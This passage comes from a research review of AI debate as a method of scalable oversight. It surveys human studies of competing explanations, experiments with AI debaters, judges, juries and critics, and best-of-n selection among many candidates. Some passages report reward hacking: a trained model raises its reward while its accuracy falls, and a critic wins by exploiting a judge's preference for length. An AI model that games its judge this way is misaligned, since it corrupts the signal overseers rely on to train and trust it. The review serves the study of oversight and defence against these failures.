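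Across seven tasks, a third of the stated beliefs matched the best-fitting model to within two percentage points, and only 8% matched Bayes' rule. In another 18%, participants gave the two robots equal weight, using the ball as evidence about the bag but ignoring what it indicated about the robots. The next table applies each rule to the two stories about the intruder.

| Rule | Share of stated beliefs | Probability of an intruder, whatever the search finds |
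|---|---|---|
| Adopt the best-fitting model | 33% | 80% |
| Weigh the models equally | 18% | 40% |
| Adopt the worst-fitting model | 12% | 0% |
| Apply Bayes' rule | 8% | 50% |

Aina and Schneider attribute most choices of the worst-fitting model to people misjudging which model fit better. These mistakes have large effects because they lead a person to the opposite conclusion. But the average stated belief was only about 5 percentage points from the Bayesian answer. A panel of judges could therefore look well calibrated on average even if hardly any members weighed the accounts correctly.

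Some participants saw the same pair of robots twice with different balls, which gave Aina and Schneider 300 pairs of beliefs. In half the pairs, both beliefs moved in the same direction even though the balls differed, as in *Tailored Stories*. Careless answers can't explain most of this, because in a later study both beliefs moved the same way in 55% of pairs when the robots drew opposite conclusions from a ball, but in only 9% when the robots agreed on the direction.

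In another variation, Aina and Schneider didn't tell participants how likely each robot was to have filled the bags. This is closer to debate, where nobody gives the judge a prior for each account. Leaving this out made almost no difference, and 44% of beliefs still followed the best-fitting model.

They also tried three robots, with the third's fit to the evidence falling between those of the other two. The share of beliefs that exactly matched the best-fitting model fell from 42% with two robots to 28% with three, while the share that weighed the models equally rose from 9% to 15%. The share that adopted any single model fell from 49% to 42%, though this could be due to chance. Pairs moved the same way whatever the evidence in 46% of cases, down from 55%, which could also be due to chance. So a third model weakened people's preference for the best fit but didn't remove it.

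Fewer than 6% of participants' beliefs were consistent with simplifying the problem by dropping one robot and weighing the other two. When participants did this, they dropped the best-fitting robot only 18% of the time.

In one of the three-robot tasks, the third robot's proposal was the average of the other two, so its prediction was the correct Bayesian answer. Participants still preferred the best-fitting model. An average of two models can't fit better than both, because its fit lies between theirs. An AI agent that honestly described the uncertainty between two accounts would have the same disadvantage before a judge who looks only at fit.

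### Contradictions are easier to spot

People do much better when the evidence contradicts a false model. Ambuehl and Thysen (2025), in *Choice with Competing Models*, had 414 people in a Zurich laboratory choose between two advisers over a series of rounds. The advisers had different theories of how an investment affected the participant's bonus, possibly through two colored counters, and each recommended an amount to invest. Participants could open up to 18 data charts, but the experimenters didn't explain how the charts related to the theories.

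Suppose an adviser claims that the investment affects the bonus only through the yellow counter. If this is right, the investment and the bonus should be unrelated among cases where the yellow counter has the same value. If a chart shows that they are still related, the adviser is wrong. Ambuehl and Thysen estimate that about three fifths of the participants found and used contradictions like this one, 24% noticed only some kinds of contradiction, and the rest made no consistent use of the data. On average, participants chose the correct adviser in 10 of the 14 rounds in which one was correct, compared with 7 for random guessing. Tripling the stakes didn't help, which suggests that the failures came from limited ability, not lack of effort.

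The median participant opened only four charts. Participants tended to pick charts on which the two theories disagreed, and rarely opened the one that would have let them estimate the best investment directly. Ambuehl and Thysen conclude that participants looked for qualitative contradictions without measuring how well each theory fit. This helps explain why they did so much better than people who had to weigh two robots when the evidence could rule out neither.

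In four more rounds, both advisers were wrong, but participants still had to choose one. They opened slightly more charts and took 68 seconds instead of 50. In three of these rounds, one adviser's theory contradicted the data less often, and about 60 to 70% of participants chose it. In the fourth, both theories contradicted the data equally often, and the choices split evenly. When people can't answer "none of these", they seem to choose the least bad account sensibly, but their choice doesn't show that they have found fault with both.

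Ambuehl and Thysen's second main finding is that when people couldn't tell which adviser was right, most of those who used the advisers' promises to decide chose cautiously, favoring the option with the better worst case. In a separate part without any data, about a third appeared to follow the more optimistic adviser, but fewer than a tenth did so once the experimenters listed the possible payoffs of each choice directly. Caution makes sense for someone deciding what to do, but it would be a problem in a verdict used to reward AI agents, because a judge who leaned toward the safest action could reward an alarming account that was probably false.

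The experiment always used two advisers, so it can't show whether people notice fewer contradictions when they have more theories to check. The advisers also couldn't revise their theories to suit the data. An AI agent that can will remove the contradictions a judge would find most easily, leaving the judge to weigh how well each theory fits the data.

### True statements that support false stories

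A story can mislead even if each factual statement in it is correct. Charles and Kendall (2025), in *Causal Narratives*, showed participants a small table of past results. Each row gave a choice (blue or green), an outcome (on or off) and a third item, which showed a symbol only when the choice was blue and the outcome was on. The choice had no effect on the outcome, which was on half the time after either color, as anyone could check by counting 16 rows.

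According to one narrative, participants should choose blue more often because the symbol appeared only after blue, and the outcome was always on when the symbol appeared. This suggests that blue causes the symbol and the symbol causes the outcome. Someone who believed it would expect the outcome to be on two thirds of the time after blue and one third of the time after green. According to a second narrative, participants should choose green more often because the outcome was always off when blue was not followed by the symbol. Both patterns were real, but neither had anything to do with the effect of the choice.

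Participants decided how often to choose blue, and the best answer was half the time. In the online sample of 1,527 people, the average share for blue was 18 percentage points higher after the first narrative than after the second. Before hearing any narrative, only a quarter of participants had chosen close to half, apparently because many had already formed their own theory from the table. So an outside narrative competes with the listener's own theory even when no one else offers a rival narrative.

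When participants heard both narratives, their average choice fell between the averages for each narrative alone. When asked directly, 92% gave both narratives some probability. This conflicts with Aina and Schneider's finding that nearly half of stated beliefs followed a single model. One possible reason is that Aina and Schneider's robots gave exact predictions, which people could copy, whereas Charles and Kendall's participants had to work out what each narrative implied.

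Giving weight to several stories doesn't necessarily protect a listener from error. The two narratives here erred in opposite directions, so someone who believed each a little could end up near the right answer. But if three agents told false stories that all favored blue, a listener who averaged them would be about as wrong as one who believed any single story.

In *Narrative Persuasion*, Barron and Fries (2024) studied persuaders who could choose their own stories. An adviser and an investor both saw ten years of a company's successes and failures. They knew that the company had changed its chief executive once and that the chance of success was constant under each one. The adviser gave the investor an account of when the change had happened and what the chance of success was under each executive. Some advisers earned more if the investor became optimistic, some if the investor became pessimistic,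 and some if the investor was accurate.

In one example, the chance of success actually fell from 66% to 50% in year 6. An adviser who wanted the investor to be optimistic could claim instead that it had risen from 33% to 72% in year 3. Only the 72% affected the adviser's pay, and the year and the 33% were chosen to make the story fit the record.

Advisers adjusted their stories in this way, and investors believed stories more when they fit better. The advisers shifted investors' beliefs even when the investors knew that the advisers had no extra information. When investors had to choose between an adviser's story and the process that actually generated the data, they chose the adviser's story 49% of the time. Barron and Fries also tried three changes to the setting to protect investors, but none brought the average investor closer to the truth.

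In this experiment, a strong rival story limited how far an adviser could mislead the investor. When the rival story fit the record better, advisers improved the fit of their own and made less biased claims about the future, as expected from the trade-off between fit and persuasion. But the investor didn't necessarily learn more from the record, because an adviser can also make a story less extreme by treating real evidence as noise.

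### How the list of alternatives changes a judgment

Psychologists have found that people's probabilities depend on how many alternatives someone names, even when the evidence stays the same. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, explain this by proposing that people judge descriptions of events, not the events themselves. Each description has some support, *s*, which measures how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability of A as opposed to B is

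P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

People usually give a broad possibility more total support when its parts are named, because naming them brings them to mind. In one of Tversky and Koehler's studies, students gave an average probability of 58% that a random death in the United States was from natural causes. When other students gave separate estimates for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, the averages added up to 73%.

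Doctors make the same mistake. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) asked doctors to estimate the probabilities of possible diagnoses for a patient with abdominal pain. When the list had two diagnoses and "none of the above," doctors gave "none of the above" 50% on average. When the list named three more diagnoses, those three and "none of the above" received a total of 69%. The doctors who saw the short list presumably knew about the other three diagnoses but didn't give them enough weight. A judge of AI debate is likely to underrate "none of these" for the same reason, and probably by more if the judge knows less about the subject than a doctor knows about abdominal pain.

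The wording of the question matters too. In *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, Fox and Rottenstreich (2003) asked people how likely it was that Sunday would be the hottest day of the coming week. Wordings that led people to think of two cases, Sunday being the hottest day or not, drew estimates toward one half, while wordings that led them to think of seven days drew estimates toward one seventh. A judge who holds a separate debate on each of five accounts may similarly start each one near 50%, for a total of 250%. Charles and Kendall found something similar when they asked for separate probabilities for two incompatible narratives, which added up to more than 100% in 40% of cases.

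These effects would lead a judge to give rival accounts too much probability in total, but another can make the judge too confident in the leading account. In *The Alternative-Outcomes Effect*, Windschitl and Wells (1998) had people imagine holding 21 of the 88 tickets in a raffle. People felt more confident of winning when five rivals held between 12 and 15 tickets each than when one rival held 52 and the other four held a few each, although the chance of winning was the same. They seemed to compare their tickets with the strongest rival's instead of with all the others combined.

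By the same reasoning, an account with a probability of 40% would seem more convincing against six rivals with 10% each than against one rival with 60%, although it is probably false in both cases. So adding accounts could lower the probability a judge gives the leading account while making the judge feel more sure of it. Windschitl and Wells found the effect mainly when people described their confidence in words or made choices, so it may be better to ask judges of AI debate for numerical probabilities.

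### From the laboratory to AI debate

Aina and Schneider knew the right answer and chose the rival models themselves, so they could tell whether a participant was adopting one model, averaging the two or applying Bayes' rule. This is rarely possible in a real debate. If a judge wrongly blames an intruder, it is hard to tell whether the judge ignored the prior, misread the log or believed a false claim about how intruders behave.

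In some ways, the participants' task was easier than judging a debate. Aina and Schneider gave them the correct prediction for each model and assured them that one of the models was true. People made large errors anyway, with no persuader trying to mislead them, so the tendency to choose the best fit doesn't depend on rhetoric. Experts might do better, since participants who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were less likely to rely on a single model.

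Other features of the experiments made the task harder. Nobody told Aina and Schneider's participants that a model fit suspiciously well, and Barron and Fries's investors couldn't question the adviser. In a debate, an opponent could point out that an agent chose its explanation after seeing the evidence, or ask what the agent would have said if the evidence had gone the other way. The experiments don't directly show how much such objections would help.

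Judges of AI debate also know that every agent wants to win, whereas Barron and Fries's investors didn't know how their adviser earned money. *Narrative Persuasion 3* (Barron and Fries, 2025) registers a follow-up experiment in which investors learn the adviser's incentives in each round. This would test whether people discount a story once they know why someone is telling it. But such discounting may not help a judge much when all the agents have the same incentive, since it gives the judge no reason to prefer one account to another.

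The largest gap concerns the number of accounts. The recent experiments on competing stories used two or three, and the older studies used longer lists but had no one arguing for the items. There is some theoretical reason to expect a judge who relies on fit to do worse with twenty accounts, because more agents can try more ways of fitting the same evidence. These experiments can't show how much worse.

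## Experiments with AI debaters and a judge

Experiments on judged debate let the debaters reply to each other, unlike most of the studies of competing stories. Nearly all of these experiments have two debaters and two possible answers, one of which is right, so they measure how well a judge does in the easiest case.

### Two debaters, two answers

Michael and colleagues had people debate questions about stories that the judges hadn't read, and the judges did better with debate than with consultancy. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, found that debate also helped when the debaters were AIs. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) added mathematics, coding and logic problems in which the judge could see everything the debaters saw. Debate didn't consistently do better on those problems than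 letting the judge answer alone. All three studies reduced multiple-choice questions to two options.

Much of debate's early success therefore seems to have come from debaters quoting evidence that the judge couldn't otherwise see. This is still useful when, for example, a judge can't read through all of a company's logs and depends on the agents to quote the lines that matter.

In Khan and colleagues' test set, human judges were wrong in 161 of 953 judgments across debate and consultancy. Most of their errors in debate were due to the honest debater, who had usually chosen poor quotes. Michael and colleagues' judges often went wrong by ending the debate too soon.

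AI judges had a more basic problem with faulty reasoning. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* examines 12 logic debates that its strongest judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, got wrong. The judge's own faulty logic caused 11 of the errors, and the losing debater had often correctly identified the flaw in the opponent's argument. So pointing out a flaw isn't enough if the judge can't recognize it. Human judges' cognitive biases also compromise debate, according to *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026).

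### People gained from debate, but most AI judges didn't

Carro and colleagues recruited 507 people to judge claims about technologies that few of them knew much about. One debate, for instance, was about American policy toward supersonic airliners in the 1970s. One debater argued, correctly, that the government had banned supersonic passenger flights, and the other argued that it had funded research and then given up. Both debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and each had three turns of up to 100 words. Participants picked a statement before and after the debate.

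Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while accuracy with consultancy stayed roughly the same, at 51.3% before and 48.8% after. The gain from debate is statistically significant, but the low starting point exaggerates it, since people who began at 41.3% and then guessed at random would have risen to about 50%. Three other groups who read debates ended between 54% and 63%, so debate probably helps people with questions like these, though not by much. A judge who was right 57.6% of the time would pick the true account out of 16 in a knockout tournament only about 11% of the time.

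When judges rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100, they were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for all verdicts in the same sample. A developer could use only the confident verdicts as rewards. This might not work as well with many accounts. Windschitl and Wells found that people can feel surer of a leading option merely because its rivals are evenly matched with each other.

AI judges had less to gain, since they already knew most of the answers:

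| Judge | Right before debate | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma 3 4B were statistically significant. Gemma, a small open model, fairly often had the right answer before the debate, but the debate then led it to a wrong one.

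Carro and colleagues also instructed AI judges to start with a true or false general belief about each technology. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, debate reinforced whichever belief it was given. Its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% with a true belief and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% with a false one. Gemini 2.5 Pro was easier to correct, and its accuracy with a false belief rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. Judges may have kept their beliefs partly because the instructions told them to argue from their assigned view, though the instructions also told them to change it if the debate gave them strong enough reasons.

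### Juries of judges

A jury might be more reliable than a single judge. In the talk *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris (2026), a cognitive scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, proposes juries as a partial remedy for debaters who steer arguments toward a judge's blind spots. Voudouris argues that juries help when jurors' errors are relatively uncorrelated. When jurors share a bias, combining their votes can amplify the error.

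Carro and colleagues found that voting made human judges slightly more accurate. A majority vote on their verdicts after the debate was right 62.5% of the time. Weighting each vote by the judge's stated confidence gave 65.3%, the best result for human judges in the study. The same method gave 45.8% before the debate. Most of that increase came from the debate, since individual verdicts in the sample were already right 61.3% of the time, and weighted voting added about four points. Letting the judges talk to each other afterward did not improve their accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

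Larger AI panels brought no reliable benefit. Carro and colleagues gave a bare majority of each panel, two judges out of three or four out of seven, the same true or false belief, which directly tested what happens when judges share an error. With three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a majority vote was right 53.8% of the time, and with seven it was right 56.3% of the time. Weighting votes by confidence gave 55.3% and 62.1%. Neither increase from three to seven judges was statistically significant, and voting mostly failed to correct the shared error.

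Discussion among AI judges improved accuracy only when the panel was diverse. Accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3% when seven judges drawn from several models discussed the debate, but fell from 50.9% to 48.1% when the judges were seven copies of one model. Requiring three copies to reach a consensus reduced accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%.

Pressure to conform explains some of this. In panels of three copies, an outvoted judge who started with the true belief abandoned it 25.8% of the time, while one who started with the false belief switched to the true one only 17.7% of the time. In diverse panels the figures were 18.7% and 25.8%, so there the discussion favored the truth. Carro and colleagues gave the judges in diverse panels different personas as well as different models, so either could explain the difference. They didn't test diverse panels that voted without discussion, the more obvious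 way to use a jury.

Judges from different companies can make the same errors, just as debaters can. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested AI juries on grading answers against written criteria, without any debate. No jury reliably beat its best single member on any of the seven sets of judgments. The study also examined 83 cases in which a cheaper type of grading model had been confidently wrong. The median verdict of three language models, from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, was the same wrong answer in 82 of them. Some of these may be mistakes in the answer key, but a jury that repeats confident errors this often provides little protection against them.

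Disagreement within a jury doesn't guarantee a good verdict. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025), an AI jury assessed 60 debates and was unanimous in only 38.3% of its decisions. The debates had no answer key, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the majority was usually right, and they chose not to rely on the jury for their main findings.

### One critic for each answer

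A weak judge may benefit more from better criticism than from additional judges. In experiments by Elasky and colleagues, one model solves a programming or logic problem and a second model agrees or disagrees with the solution. A weaker model then judges whether the solution is right. Elasky and colleagues scored the judge on how well it recognized both right and wrong solutions. Adding the critic raised this score by 7 to 16 points over open consultancy for three of five debater-judge pairings and made no measurable difference for the other two.

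Most of the benefit came from catching errors. On the three successful pairings, the critic reduced the rate at which judges accepted wrong solutions by 7 to 10 percentage points, and judges rejected right solutions about as often as before. This matters for training because rewarding a wrong solution reinforces flawed reasoning.

In the pairings where the critic helped, it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked its objections. In the two pairings where it didn't help, the critic was about as good as the judge, and the judge checked solutions much less often once it had a critic's opinion to summarize. With only five pairings, it is hard to say which difference mattered more. A developer can measure both before relying on debate.

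Rebuttals had no measurable effect, and a single criticism provided most of the benefit. This is encouraging for a judge of 20 accounts, who could hear one criticism of each account instead of 190 debates between pairs. The judge could still accept several incompatible accounts or none, as with the separate debates on the lost database. Programming and logic problems also suit this method unusually well, because a critic can offer a counterexample that the judge can work through, while a critic who doubts that an intruder stole a password usually has no evidence that decisive.

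Elasky and colleagues didn't train their models on the verdicts. Such training adds the risk of reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit its judge's mistakes instead of doing the task better. Kenton and colleagues trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. Without a critic, the model's reward kept rising even as its solutions became less accurate. The judge remained reliable for much longer when they also trained the same model to act as a critic.

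Peak accuracy rose only from 72.6% to 74.7%, compared with 77.3% for a model trained with the answer key. Accuracy also stayed near its peak as training continued, which is the more useful result. Developers would need debate for tasks without an answer key, where nobody can tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

The critic could hack the judge too. In early runs without a word limit, its criticisms kept getting longer, and it won almost every debate because the judge favored length. Kenton and colleagues prevented this by limiting criticisms to between 50 and 150 words, but the limit also stopped the critic from explaining complicated objections. They think debate training will probably lead to hacking unless developers restrict the debaters. With an even weaker judge, hacking began sooner, but an additional round of debate offset this. So rebuttals may be more useful in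 training than Elasky and colleagues found them to be without training.

A debate among five agents would probably need similar limits, but they might be harder to set, because each agent would have to divide the same 150 words among four rivals instead of using them all to criticize one solution.

### Advisers who can concede

Debaters usually have to defend an answer to the end, even if their opponent has convinced them. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared this with a procedure that lets debaters concede. They used 620 cases in which two strong models gave different answers to a difficult multiple-choice question and one was right. In the debate condition, each model defended its answer for five turns. In "disagreement resolution," the models looked for the specific point they disagreed on, and either could adopt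 the other's answer. A weaker model then gave the verdict.

| Method | Judge's average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Two advisers who don't interact | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |

One of the two advisers was always right, so picking one at random would have scored 50%. Judges did no better than that with debate, and they did better when the advisers never responded to each other. This is one of the worst recent results for debate. The debaters were untrained, the judges (GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3 4B) were very weak, and the questions were written for experts.

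With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as advisers, disagreement resolution beat debate by an average of 6.3 points for the weakest judges, but did about 3 points worse than debate for stronger ones. This is probably because the judge had very little to do. Both pairs of advisers reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and the judge accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. Deferring to the advisers helps a judge who would otherwise choose badly, but it makes no use of a stronger judge's ability to follow the argument.

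This is a serious weakness in a method of supervision. Jiang and colleagues assume that the advisers are honest, but if the advisers agreed on a false answer, the judge would almost always accept it. The method also did no better than always trusting the stronger adviser, which was right 64.6% of the time on average, although a judge wouldn't normally know which adviser was stronger.

Letting agents concede could still make a case with many accounts more manageable. Twenty agents might withdraw most of their accounts, leaving the judge with two or three. But the agent with the true account might withdraw it under pressure, as outvoted judges did in Carro and colleagues' panels of identical models.

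### Groups of three to seven agents

Experiments with more than two agents usually let them change their answers. *Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates* (Bilgin, Sami and Licato, 2026) comes closest to debate among many accounts, because it varied the number of agents and included a judge. Three, five or seven agents answered each question and argued for their answers. If they all agreed after the first round, that answer stood. Otherwise the judge, GPT-5 mini, scored each agent's argument on eight qualities, such as logical structure and use of evidence, and favored the answer whose supporters had the highest average score. The agents then had a second round of argument. If the judge's favorite changed or its scores were tied, a majority vote usually decided.

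These are the results when all the agents were copies of Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model:

| Questions | Possible answers | One agent, no judge | 3 agents | 5 agents | 7 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA (general reasoning) | 2 | 59.2% | 68.2% | 67.2% | 64.8% |
| CUAD (contracts) | 2 | 64.8% | 64.8% | 64.2% | 63.2% |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 4 | 55.0% | 67.2% | 68.4% | 68.2% |
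| MMLU-Pro (harder academic questions) | 10 | 39.0% | 39.2% | 44.0% | 45.2% |

As the number of agents increased from three to seven, accuracy fell slightly on questions with two possible answers and rose by six points on those with ten. These results don't establish that more agents help when there are more possible answers. With Llama 3.1 8B as the agents, accuracy on the ten-answer questions showed no clear trend (46.0%, 48.8% and 46.8%). Each set had only 100 questions, and repeated runs typically differed by two or three points. For Phi-4-mini, accuracy on the ten-answer questions rose by about as much under a simple majority vote, so the judge probably didn't cause the increase.

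The number of answers is also confounded with difficulty. The ten-answer questions are harder in other ways, and a single agent did much worse on them too. Accuracy was about the same on the four-answer questions as on the two-answer ones. To measure the effect of adding answers, one would have to ask the same questions with two, four and ten options.

Adding agents also didn't necessarily add accounts, since the agents could agree from the start or change their minds.

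The judge in this experiment was also stronger than most of the agents, the reverse of scalable oversight. GPT-5 mini answered 83.4% of the contract questions correctly by itself, but when it judged three copies of Phi-4-mini, the final answer was right only 64.8% of the time. The judge could do little with its own knowledge because the procedure only let it score the agents' arguments. It couldn't reject all of them, and it had no say when the agents were unanimously wrong.

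*L-MAD* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) avoids the confound with difficulty by using only yes-or-no questions about whether given articles of Japanese law support a conclusion. Between two and five copies of Qwen3-8B, each with a different expert persona, discussed every question for up to five rounds and then voted. Accuracy rose modestly with more agents and fell with more rounds, as agents began to endorse one another's mistakes. The gain from more agents resembles the benefit of taking more votes, and the yes-or-no format meant there were never more than two accounts to choose between. Groups of three copies of a weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B, averaged 68.5% when they discussed and voted, compared with 73.1% for a vote among three independent answers.

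Wu, Li and Li (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, compared teams of three and four agents on puzzles about which characters are telling the truth. The fourth agent was the strongest, so any improvement could have come from its ability instead of the number of agents. The results do show that a correct minority has difficulty prevailing. When most of the group was wrong, Gemini 2.5 Flash still reached the right answer 34.4% of the time, but the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did so only 3.6% of the time in one team. Groups solved 69.3% of puzzles with four characters and 36.0% of those with eight. Larger puzzles have more possible solutions, but they also require longer chains of reasoning, so this decline doesn't isolate the effect of additional accounts either.

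Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, used three agents in every test, so they didn't measure the effect of adding more. They compared majority votes before and after discussion for ten combinations of three models. On common-sense questions with five options, discussion lowered accuracy for all ten combinations. The largest fall was on MMLU, where one copy of Llama 3.1 8B and two of Mistral 7B went from 40.0% to 28.0%. On arithmetic word problems, which have no list of options, six of the ten combinations improved. Discussion therefore worked best where there were the most possible answers, but those questions were also on a different subject.

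Agents don't always yield to each other, though. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had groups of two or three models discuss 50 opinion questions. The models expressed strong agreement in 71% to 96% of replies when told to be friendly, and in 10% to 19% when told to be hostile. But in 92% to 97% of comparisons, a model's final choice was the same as its first. The questions had no right answers, so this doesn't show whether the models should have changed their minds. It does mean a judge can't take polite agreement as a sign that one agent has convinced another.

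### What nobody has measured

The agents could change their answers in all five of these studies, and only Bilgin and colleagues used a judge to choose between the answers.

| Study | Agents | Possible answers | Who decided | Did questions with more answers differ in other ways? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bilgin and colleagues | 3, 5 or 7 | 2, 4 or 10 | AI judge or majority vote | Yes |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 2 to 5 | 2 | Vote | No, always two answers |
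| Wu and colleagues | 3 or 4 | More in larger puzzles | Majority vote | Yes |
| Wynn and colleagues | 3 | 4, 5 or no list | Majority vote | Yes |
| Qian | 2 or 3 | Set list for each question | Nobody | No right answers |

No published experiment seems to have had three or more AI debaters defend fixed, incompatible answers before one judge. The prediction that a judge's accuracy falls as the number of accounts grows therefore rests on theory and on experiments with people.

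The experiment wouldn't be difficult to run. Researchers could take questions with ten options, assign debaters to the right answer and to one, two, four or nine of the wrong ones, and keep the judge and the length of each argument the same. Debates with more debaters would then be longer, so a second version would have to hold the total length constant. In some of the debates, no one should defend the right answer, and the judge should be free to reject every answer the debaters defend.

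## Experiments with AI judges choosing among many candidates

Developers often have a model write several answers to a question and then have an AI judge pick the best one. Experiments on this practice, known as best-of-n selection, have tested judges with from two to hundreds of candidates. They provide only indirect evidence about judging many accounts in a debate, because nobody argues for or against the candidates.

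### Scores, pairs and lists

A judge can score each candidate without seeing the others, compare candidates two at a time, or read the whole list and rank it. For 20 candidates, scoring each one separately takes 20 judgments, a knockout tournament takes 19, comparing every pair takes 190, and ranking the whole list takes one.

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) tested judges that scored answers separately, compared them in pairs or ranked them in a list, and measured how often they put two answers in the same order as human raters did. On one set of conversations, GPT-4o's best results were 83.6% with separate scores, 87.3% with pairs and 86.8% with lists. Smaller judges often did better with separate scores, perhaps because only a fairly capable model can benefit from seeing the candidates together. Ranking the list directly was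 more accurate than first writing out a preference for every pair, but the order of the candidates affected it more than any other format.

### Accurate scores and poor choices

A judge's scores can look accurate on average without helping it much to choose between answers to the same question. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 questions. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores across all the answers, but only 0.27 among answers to the same question. Much of the overall agreement came from GPT-5 telling questions with mostly good answers from questions with mostly poor ones. That doesn't help a judge of debate, because the accounts it compares all answer the same question.

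GPT-5 picked the best of the four answers 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The main problem was ties. GPT-5 could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 values, and it gave equal scores to 67% of pairs. At least two answers shared the top score 99% of the time, so the final choice was nearly always partly random. Three of the four answers came from the same model, which probably made ties more common than they would be among accounts that contradict each other.

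Landesberg asked GPT-5 to compare answers side by side in 3,662 pairs where both had the same score but one was in fact better. GPT-5 nearly always chose one, and it was right 78.5% of the time. So when a judge gives the intruder and the migration agent the same score, the evidence may still favor one of them.

Comparing pairs may not be better for choosing among four answers. In a smaller test, GPT-5 achieved 69% of the possible improvement over a random choice when it compared all six pairs for each question, and 80% when it scored each answer separately. GPT-4.1-mini achieved 12% with pairs and 26% with scores. These tests covered only 40 and 100 questions, so they don't establish that scores are better either. Another way to break ties is to score each answer five times and average the results. In a test on 500 questions, this cut the share of questions with a tied top score from 99%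 to 29%, and accuracy rose by three points.

Developers can also overestimate a judge by testing it on easy cases. When Landesberg included deliberately unhelpful answers, the overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82, although GPT-5 was no better at choosing among the good answers. A test of a debate judge should therefore use false accounts that are about as plausible as the true one.

### From five candidates to 640

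The most direct evidence on how the number of options affects accuracy comes from *Overwhelmed by Choice* (Lin, Seth and colleagues, 2026), which tested models on the same tasks with more and more wrong options. On a medical diagnosis task, GPT-5.4 was right 98.5% of the time with five options, 77.5% with 160 and 49.0% with 640.

For comparison with this decline, the last column below shows the accuracy with 160 options that the simple model used earlier for a single choice among many accounts predicts for each judge. That model gives the right option a fixed weight and every wrong option a weight of 1. Here, the right option's weight is set to match the judge's accuracy with five options.

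| Judge and task | 5 options | 160 options | Predicted for 160 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, diagnosis | 98.5% | 77.5% | 62% |
| Qwen3-30B, finding a relevant passage | 99.3% | 91.2% | 78% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, finding a relevant passage | 95.3% | 62.2% | 34% |
| Phi-4-mini, finding a relevant passage | 88.0% | 28.7% | 16% |
| Phi-4-mini, diagnosis | 85.0% | 9.0% | 12% |

In four of the five rows, accuracy fell more slowly than the simple model predicts, probably because many of the added options were easy to dismiss. Debaters would try to make every account hard to dismiss, so a debate judge might not do as well.

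The longer prompts don't explain the decline. Lin and colleagues added up to 7,520 tokens (word fragments) of irrelevant text without adding options, and accuracy never changed by more than 8.5 points. Accuracy still declined when Llama 3.1 8B reasoned step by step, criticized its own choice or compared options in pairs. Splitting the options into small groups, picking one from each and then choosing among the winners raised accuracy by about 20 points with 160 options. This is some support for knockout tournaments, though the method used groups instead of pairs.

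In *Time to REFLECT* (2026), judges were less accurate at picking out one sound piece of research by an AI agent when there were four to seven flawed ones than when there was only one. The drop was largest when they had to compare long records of how the agents had worked, which suggests that long accounts may make choosing harder.

### The order of the list

The order of the candidates affects the verdict even when there are only two. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four AI judges chose the better of two summaries. Swapping the order reversed the verdict in 24% of cases for the most consistent judge and 53% for the least consistent.

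Models favor early options more as lists get longer. With 160 possible diagnoses, the three open models that Lin and colleagues tested made between 46% and 81% of their choices from the first fifth of the list, although the right answers were equally likely to appear anywhere in it. A wrong option near the top was also harder to displace when the right answer came late. Human judges may be no less biased, since *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) found that people choosing from a list preferred early positions far more than most AI models did.

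Shuffling the candidates helps, and like comparing a pair in both orders, it turns a fixed error into a random one. In *Permutation-Consensus Listwise Judging for Robust Factuality Evaluation*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked judges to find the most factually reliable of four answers. Combining the verdicts from seven different orders raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 86.0% to 91.3% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 86.3% to 89.7%, though Claude's gain could be due to chance. Repeating the same order seven times gave no reliable gain.

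But a judge who prefers longer accounts will prefer them whatever order they appear in. *Rotation Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that averaging over orders doesn't correct a judge's preferences, and that a judge whose verdicts no longer depend on order may still be inaccurate.

### When A beats B, B beats C and C beats A

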